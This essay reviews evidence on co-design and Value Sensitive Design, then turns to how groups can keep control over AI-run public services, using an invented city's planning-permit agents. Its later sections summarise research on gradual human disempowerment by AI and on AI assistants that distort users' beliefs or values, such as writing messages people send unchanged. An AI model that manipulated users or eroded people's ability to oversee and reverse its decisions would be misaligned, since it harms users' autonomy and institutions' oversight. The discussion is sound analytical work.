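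One of the two studies had no separate control group. In the other, Chinese patients with high blood pressure received exercise counselling that patients and their families had helped develop, while the comparison group received routine monitoring. The counselled patients exercised more, but they might have done so with any competent counselling. Isolating the effect of co-design would have required giving the comparison group counselling that professionals developed alone.

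DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues (2016), in *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games*, came closer to that comparison. They examined 58 computer games meant to promote healthy habits such as exercise, all tested in randomised trials, and grouped them by how users had taken part in the design. Games made with participatory design had a standardised effect on behaviour of 0.075 (0.017 to 0.133), compared with 0.520 (0.150 to 0.890) for games that users had only tested.

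The size of this gap is surprising, but it doesn't show that participation made the games worse. Researchers randomly assigned players to games, but not games to design methods. Teams that chose participatory design may have taken on harder problems or had less money left for programming.

DeSmet and colleagues also found that games had larger effects when users had helped design the challenge as equal partners, and smaller effects when users had designed the characters or the game world. They found more support for asking users for ideas and feedback than for making them equal partners. These findings are plausible leads for designers, but with so many comparisons among 58 games, some differences would appear by chance.

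Newer reviews have had similar results. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement*, published in June 2026, covers 38 digital programmes on young children's exercise, diet and sleep. Of the 24 that involved parents or other users in development, 16 showed some evidence of working (67%), compared with 10 of the other 14 (71%). Some of the 24 only piloted their content with users, so the average could hide a benefit from deeper involvement. For *Co-designing care for multimorbidity*, Sumner, Ng and colleagues (2024) screened 14,376 reports on care for people with several illnesses. Of the 13 eligible reports, two reported effects on health and well-being.

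### Is every project too different to test?

Supporters of participatory design have long doubted that trials can capture its value. DeSmet and colleagues set out the practical argument that a team often learns what matters only during the design process, so nobody can specify a fair comparison in advance. A result from a union's page make-up system may also not apply to a hospital's shift handover, because the two have little in common.

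The CORE trial largely answers this objection. Its nine teams chose different problems and made different changes, but the researchers had to specify in advance only the procedure, each team's start date and the measure they would use at the end. Doctors test psychotherapy in a similar way, although the conversations differ from patient to patient.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of outcome measure. Comparing projects with different aims requires a common measure, which may be far from what any of them tried to improve. In Victoria, measuring whether people could reach their support worker might have shown a benefit that the recovery scale missed. Researchers could avoid this problem by having each group name its own goal before the work starts, then asking people who took no part in the design how far the service has met that goal.

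Another reply is that participation is valuable in itself. People should have a say in systems that govern their work or their care, just as they should have a vote even if a panel of experts would choose better ministers. This seems right, and no trial could refute it. The Norwegian metalworkers could claim a right to be heard without first proving that they would plan production better than their managers.

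Someone who defends participation because it gives people a say still needs evidence before promising a hospital healthier patients. Researchers can also check whether people got that say. They can count how many of the participants' proposals the organisation carried out and how many it rejected, and ask why it rejected them and whether participants could have stopped the project. *Participants' view on personal gains and PD process* (2014) reports that participants in a large health-care project said they got most of the benefits that participatory design researchers expect. That is relevant evidence for this defence, though people who felt ignored may have left before anyone asked them.

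Participation also takes time and effort. Someone in a CORE design group spent about twelve hours in training and meetings while living with a severe mental illness or caring for someone who did. If the main result is a new voicemail message, a short phone survey might have achieved it with much less effort. Some participants would still prefer the meetings, but organisers should tell them beforehand how much the meetings are likely to change.

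### A comparison that could settle the matter

The 2021 review *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research* found that none of the studies it covered tested the effect of participation itself, and it recommends controlled trials that vary how much people take part. A trial planned for aged-care services in Australia or elsewhere may help somewhat, because its protocol, *Evaluating the Co‐Design and Implementation of a Multicomponent Intervention to Improve Communication*, includes surveys, interviews and observations to work out what co-design contributed to any effect. But interviews can't replace a comparison group that receives a programme designed by professionals in the usual way.

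Suppose a health service wants a new appointment system in each of its clinics. A fair trial could run as follows:

1. Assign clinics at random to co-design or to conventional design, in which professionals interview a few users and test the finished screens. Give both groups the same money, time and technical staff.
2. Have someone outside the project record whether each clinic followed its method.
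3. Ask a panel that doesn't know which method a clinic used to compare the finished systems.
4. A year later, ask patients who took no part in the design how easily they can get the care they need, and check their answers against the clinic's records. Include patients who never use the system because they have no smartphone.

The number of clinics depends on the size of effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

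n = 15.7 / d²

people if they are all independent of one another. Patients at one clinic are not, because they share its staff and its appointment system. The number therefore has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients questioned per clinic and r is a correlation that measures how much patients of the same clinic resemble one another. The CORE researchers planned for an effect of 0.35, 30 people per team and a correlation of 0.1, and the correlation turned out to be 0.02. With 30 patients per clinic, the rough totals are:

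| Effect to detect | Correlation within a clinic | Clinics per group | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.02 | 7 | 420 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 17 | 1,020 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 21 | 1,260 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 51 | 3,060 |

The higher correlation is the safer assumption, because each clinic would have its own system, and a bad one would affect all its patients. An effect of 0.2 is more realistic than 0.35, since the conventional systems would be decent too. Under these assumptions, a study would need about 100 clinics, which is far more than a university research group could manage but possible for a national health service that is going to buy the systems anyway.

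Researchers could run a cheaper experiment first. They would give many design teams the same brief and two weeks to work on it, with half the teams assigned at random to VSD or co-design and the rest to conventional methods. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used would then check the designs for flaws that could seriously harm stakeholders. If 60% of the conventional designs had such a flaw and 30% of the others did, about 42 teams per group would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would also show whether teams using the same method arrive at similar designs, which nobody has measured on this scale. If the panel found no difference between the groups, a health service would have little reason to pay for the trial in 100 clinics.

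## Designing AI so that groups keep control of shared decisions

A clinic's new appointment system could do well in such a trial even if nobody at the clinic could change it, because the trial would measure how easily patients get care. A system that a distant supplier controls may serve patients well for years. Collective agency, the ability to decide and act as a group, is a separate outcome, and it may become more important as AI takes over work that used to require people's cooperation.

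### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests, though imperfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people's work and thought.
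3. AI will make much of that work and thought unnecessary, and competition will reward organisations that replace people with it.
4. Organisations that depend less on people have less reason to respond to them.
5. Losses in one area add to losses in others. For example, rich automated firms can influence politics and culture, which can then speed up automation.
6. The loss could become permanent, because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

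The argument depends mostly on step 4. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army. Because they can refuse, the government has a reason to keep them fairly content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI agents did most of the office work, a refusal would hurt the government much less. People could still vote, but they would have few ways to make the government respect the result.

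All of this can happen while AI systems obey their users. A bank or ministry whose agents do exactly what it wants no longer needs the clerks who used to object, leak documents or go on strike.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' labour and so have less incentive to look after those citizens. It recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. Norway also has a large oil income but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong parties, courts and unions before it found oil. Its example supports acting early, but also suggests that the outcome isn't inevitable.

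### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, contains the most detailed objections. One is that if nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. This would leave a small number of people very rich and powerful but would not disempower everyone. Another is that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

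One reply is that people can keep legal ownership or official positions after losing the power that came with them. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say over how the government spends it. However, British kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have overlooked. The objection seems strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but much weaker against the narrower claim that most people would. If a city's residents have no say in decisions, they have little reason to care whether a dozen executives or the executives' software makes those decisions.

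A group can delegate a decision to AI and still keep the ability to take it back. One argument for delegating is that people are often selfish and incompetent, and letting them overrule a wiser system might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), automation alone isn't disempowerment, since people routinely delegate while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. They lose power when they can no longer shape important objectives, challenge decisions or revise the arrangements that govern the AI.

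A third objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that better AI will be there to help. This objection holds only if people keep the ability to respond. A council that has dismissed its planning staff may see that its AI system is making bad decisions but have nobody who can take over.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor and show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would slow them, such as political movements and conflict. The Hollywood strikes are an example of such opposition. But the writers could stop production because studios needed their scripts, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would be much weaker. Jedlička is right that people will fight back, but Kulveit and colleagues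 give a reason to worry about how much they will achieve if they start late.

### A city that runs planning permits through AI agents

The design steps described earlier can be tried on collective agency. The city in this example and all its figures are invented.

The city has 300,000 residents and receives about 6,000 planning applications a year, or 120 each working week. AI agents check each application against the city's rules, notify the neighbours and decide simple cases, while planning officers decide the rest.

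Applicants and officers are direct stakeholders, while neighbours, tenants and people who would like to move to the city are indirect ones. To account for collective agency, the team also has to ask which of these people can act as a group. The tenants have an association, the officers have a union and the builders have a federation. People who would like to move to the city have no organisation, so somebody has to speak for them.

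The team then derives norms. The three abilities listed in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* are a reasonable start, and the table below restates them as norms for this city. As in any value hierarchy, each norm needs requirements that someone can check.

| Norm | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Residents can contest a rule as a group | Any 200 residents, or a registered association, can challenge a rule. The city publishes the decisions made under it within 14 days, and the council votes within 60. | Count the days for every challenge. Once a year, ask a group that has never used the procedure to try it. |
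| The council can change the rules | The agents apply a new rule within 10 working days of the vote, without needing the supplier's permission. | Run 200 old applications under the new rule. The agents must handle at least 196 correctly. |
| Staff can run the service without the system | With the agents switched off for two weeks, staff decide at least 120 of the 240 applications that arrive. | Hold an unannounced drill every year. Officers from another city review 60 of the decisions and may find serious errors in no more than three. |

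Suppose the agents may approve any loft conversion under 40 m², and the tenants' association notices that landlords are using this rule to divide family flats into small rooms. Every permit follows the rule, so an appeal against a single permit would fail, and a right to an explanation would get each tenant only an accurate explanation. In their case for a "right to AI", Mushkani and colleagues argue that rights to explanation or to contest a decision mostly belong to individuals, and they call for a "power right" that lets communities shape a system's objectives and rules.

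The association collects 240 signatures. The city publishes 310 decisions, which show that 90 of the conversions added three or more rooms to a rented building. On day 52 the council votes to send conversions in rented buildings to an officer. In the first test, the agents handle only 191 of the 200 old applications correctly, so the city delays the change. A corrected version gets 198 right and goes live on the eighth working day.

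The drill is the most expensive requirement. If an application takes five hours by hand and an officer has 30 hours a week for casework, one officer can decide 12 applications in two weeks, so the city needs ten officers to pass. If it had cut its staff to six because the agents did most of the work, those six could decide only 72. Hiring four more officers at €60,000 each would cost €240,000 a year, or €40 per application.

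One objection is that this pays people to preserve a skill the city no longer needs. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that institutions shouldn't preserve manual work for its own sake, and that not every worker or citizen has to be able to reproduce what an AI system does. But it also argues that delegation needs "a usable chain of understanding", and that the danger is that institutions "will confuse successful completion with accountable practice". A planning department could issue correct permits for five years while the last person who could explain the rules retires. The requirement to handle half the normal load, instead of all of it, is a compromise between these concerns, and somebody has to choose the fraction, as with the threshold for a value dam.

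The city could meet all three requirements and still have little collective agency. If AI agents also write the councillors' briefings, the council may be able to change a rule in ten days but never hear of a reason to do so. A target for how often councillors reject the briefings' advice wouldn't help, because they could meet it by rejecting good advice.

Collective agency can also harm outsiders. Residents who can easily change planning rules may use that power to block new housing, and the people who would have lived there can't vote in the city. A national minimum for new homes would protect them but take away some of the residents' control.

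### Where the steps strain

In most VSD projects, a team builds requirements into a product. In this city, only the ten-day rule change is mainly an engineering requirement. The deadline for a vote binds the council, and the drill binds whoever sets the staffing budget, so a supplier could not deliver either of these even with an excellent system.

Testing each product separately also misses the combined effect that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose the city runs housing benefits, school places and parking through agents too, and each department passes its own drill by borrowing staff from the others. If a shared supplier fails, all the departments will need the same staff in the same week. To test for this, the city would have to switch off several services together, which would be far more disruptive than a drill in one office.

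Even one of these services may depend on several firms, with one training the underlying model, another building the permit agents and a third providing the maps. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, show how this limits what a design team can do. They define power as the ability to get a design decision made even against resistance. Their main example is Apple, which controls the software on which other companies' phone apps depend. In 2017 Apple cut off apps' access to the addresses of nearby network devices because some apps were using them to work out where people were. This protected privacy, but it also disabled apps that used the addresses for legitimate network services. Developers who wanted to protect privacy and keep those services running could no longer do both.

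Jacobs and colleagues identify four factors that determine how power affects a VSD project:

- how far control over the whole system is spread among different actors
- whether the team works on the core or on something that depends on it
- when others can use their power
- which of the three kinds of investigation that power affects

The city is in a weak position on most of these. It doesn't control the core model that its permit system depends on, and the supplier can change that model after the system is running. The council might settle what fairness means for planning permits and then find, during the technical work, that the model doesn't apply the council's rule reliably.

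Spreading control more widely doesn't remove the problem. Jacobs and colleagues also discuss blockchains, shared databases that no single company runs. Changing a blockchain requires agreement among developers, network operators and others, and a core group of developers often has extra rights. If a planning system needed consent from so many parties, it might protect the city from a single supplier, but the council would find it harder to change a rule in ten days.

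### Can VSD account for power?

VSD's critics say that the method has no account of power, and its founders largely agree. In their list of unsolved problems, Friedman and colleagues write that many projects have assumed that the team's own practices, company policy or the law would support "doing the right thing". They also distinguish "power to" from "power over". In the city's case, good software can give the council more power to change a rule, while a supplier that can withdraw the software has power over the council.

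The statement mostly raises further questions: which theory of power VSD should adopt, how to identify power relations during a project, and whether VSD could be used to expose them. The last idea seems the most practical. Before asking anyone about values, a team could list each component of the system, who can change it, how much notice they must give and what the city could do if it objected. An outsider could easily repeat this, and two teams reading the same contracts should get similar answers. The list might show that the supplier can replace the model overnight while the city needs ten days to test a new rule.

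Such a list shows a weakness but does not fix it. Mushkani's participation ledger addresses the weakness more directly by combining vouchers for pausing a function with tests that engineers can rerun on each new version. The city's 200 old applications could serve as such a test. But the maker of the underlying model may have thousands of other customers and little reason to agree to either the vouchers or the tests.

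The city could get more leverage by buying jointly with other cities. Forty cities that refuse to buy without a right to test new versions would be harder to ignore than one. Jacobs and colleagues observe that app developers have put some pressure on platform owners through public criticism and coalitions, although the owners still made the decisions. Joint buying is closer to the unions' collective resource approach than to the methods in VSD manuals.

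### When restraint costs money

Keeping spare officers adds only €40 to the city's cost per application, but a neighbouring city that keeps none can charge lower fees and advertise the saving. Builders complain, and a mayor who promises cheaper permits wins the next election. Because each budget looks sensible compared with the neighbour's, the city becomes unable to run its own planning service without any resident having decided that it should.

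A national law could end this contest by requiring every city to hold the drill. Imposing such a rule is harder when the competitors are countries or AI companies in different countries. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic that these competitors can cooperate, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. That may be true of the leading companies, but there are thousands of cities and ordinary firms, and they probably need a shared rule that someone enforces.

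### When the system changes what people want

Every method for eliciting values assumes that people's answers are their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead the person into thinking that the area is degraded scrubland, or press them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Even if the person sees everything clearly, they could run short of time and ask the assistant to write their public comment, which might then not express their view.

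Suppose the city surveys its residents two years after introducing the agents and finds that 80% are content with the loft rule. They may have learned that the rule works well, but they may also have asked an assistant that described it favourably, or stopped imagining that the rule could be different. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI produces more of the culture that people get their ideas from.

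A team can record what residents want before the system starts and compare it with their later answers. The comparison can show where opinions have changed, so that people can debate why. The team can also ask people to explain their reasons in a meeting where nobody uses an AI assistant. Neither step establishes which answers are authentic, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A council that always preferred the older answers would ignore what its residents had learned.

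### Measures of individual agency

Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects people's control over their lives, but mostly one person at a time.

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting in the world. They used GPT-4.1 to write simulated user requests, selected 500 for each of six kinds of behaviour, and gave all 3,000 to 20 models. OpenAI's o3 model scored each reply, starting at ten points and subtracting for listed faults.

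| What the assistant should do | Average score across the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Ask when a request lacks crucial information | 12.8% |
| Follow the user's values, even odd ones | 41.6% |
| Correct a false statement in what the user writes | 30.7% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Help the user learn without giving away the answer | 30.5% |
| Decline to act as a partner or a personal professional adviser | 37.2% |

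Newer models have replaced these 20, so the scores are less useful now than the method. People's ratings of the replies also show how hard it is to agree on what agency requires. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between individual people and the average of the others was only 0.32, while agreement between o3 and the average human rating was 0.58. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst on following unusual values, at 23.3%. In those tests a user might care more about palindromic numbers than money, and some people would think a good assistant should question that.

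Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were greatest in personal matters such as relationships, where some users repeatedly asked Claude to write messages for them and apparently sent them unchanged.

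These rates are low, but with so many users they still represent many people. The figures mostly measure potential, because the researchers could rarely see what users did after the chat. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why. Users also gave conversations with this level of potential a thumbs-up more often than usual. A company that trains its model on such ratings could therefore reward these conversations, and a city that judged its agents by residents' satisfaction could make the same mistake.

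In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied VSD to OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer. They used a language model to help code 73,093 Reddit posts by users for the value at stake and whether the agent had met it. The value was met in 67.7% of posts where the reported outcome was how well the agent did a task, 34.7% where it was a burden on the user's resources, and 10.7% where it was exposure to risk. Values were mostly unmet wherever people described supervising the agent. People who post on Reddit aren't typical, and those with a problem have more reason to write. Still, the results are a reason for concern for the planning officers, whose job would increasingly be supervision.

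A newer project, MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tests models in longer conversations for behaviour that helps or harms people. It too concerns effects on individuals.

All four measure individual agency. Sharma and colleagues say so explicitly, explaining that for privacy reasons they could analyse only single conversations. A group can lose control even if every member does well on these measures. Suppose 500 residents ask an assistant to help them write letters objecting to a new road. The assistant states each resident's view faithfully, so no resident loses agency by these measures. The city's agents then reduce the 500 letters to one line in a briefing, and the council approves the road without discussion.

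Sharma and colleagues' treatment of lost skills shows the same gap. They don't think people with GPS are disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, provided they can still judge and act in line with their values. That seems right for a driver, but a planning department that has forgotten how to assess an application has lost its main protection against the supplier, even if each officer is happier in the new job.

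### Measures and designs for groups

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies, including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws become. These measures concern collective agency, but they are too broad for a city to use in deciding which contract to change. The city's own figures are narrower: the days needed to change a rule, the share of residents' challenges that reach a vote, and the results of the drill. Other cities could collect the same figures and compare them, which would be a first step toward a usable measure. Such figures would show whether a group can act, but not whether it acts wisely or whether the people at a hearing represent anyone else.

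Full-Stack Alignment, a research programme that the Meaning Alignment Institute and other researchers set out in 2025, tries to design for groups directly. An AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with what other people value. The programme starts from this concern, which is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, and so aims to align institutions as well as AI systems. It proposes "thick models of value", which represent people's lasting reasons and shared norms instead of only their choices. In the planning example, a thin record would show only that a resident rejected a building. A thicker record would include her reason, that she wants children to be able to play in the street, and a different building might be compatible with that.

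The programme applies this idea to markets, democratic regulation and AI agents that negotiate for people, among other things. A negotiating agent that knew the resident's reason could look for a design that also suited the builder. But the builder wouldn't have to negotiate, however well the agent described her values. Full-Stack Alignment so far proposes how to design for collective agency but doesn't measure it. Someone with authority over each institution would have to adopt the plan.

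### Design, law and bargaining

A sceptic can argue that design is irrelevant to whether groups keep control. The repair workers' union at Örebro succeeded in stopping a computer system it had not designed, while UTOPIA's design for newspaper work failed when management refused to adopt it. A button that lets the council change a rule is useless if the contract forbids the council to use it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, likewise argues that politics can protect people from the kinds of disempowerment that redistributing money can't cure, since they will keep the power to vote and regulate.

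The best argument for design is that people need to be able to use their legal rights. Suppose the law lets the council change any planning rule, but the loft rule exists only in the training of a supplier's model. The council can vote to change the rule, but it must then wait for the supplier to retrain the model and has no way to check the result. If the rule is instead in a document that the agents consult, and the city owns the 200 test applications, the council can change the rule and check the result within days. Similarly, a council may have full authority to end a contract but never do so because thousands of applicants would wait months for a permit.

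Law and bargaining matter more than design, because they determine whether a supplier has to respond at all. If nobody can enforce a design feature, the supplier can remove it with a software update. But design still matters, because a poor design can make a right so hard to use that nobody does.

Before it signs the contract, the city should demand readable rules, its own copy of the records and a right to test new versions. It has the most leverage then, because it still has its officers and several suppliers want its business. Five years later, with six officers left and the records in a supplier's format, it would depend on the supplier's goodwill to get these terms. The yearly drill preserves some of the city's leverage, because a supplier has to take a threat to switch the agents off seriously when it knows the staff have just run the service for two weeks.
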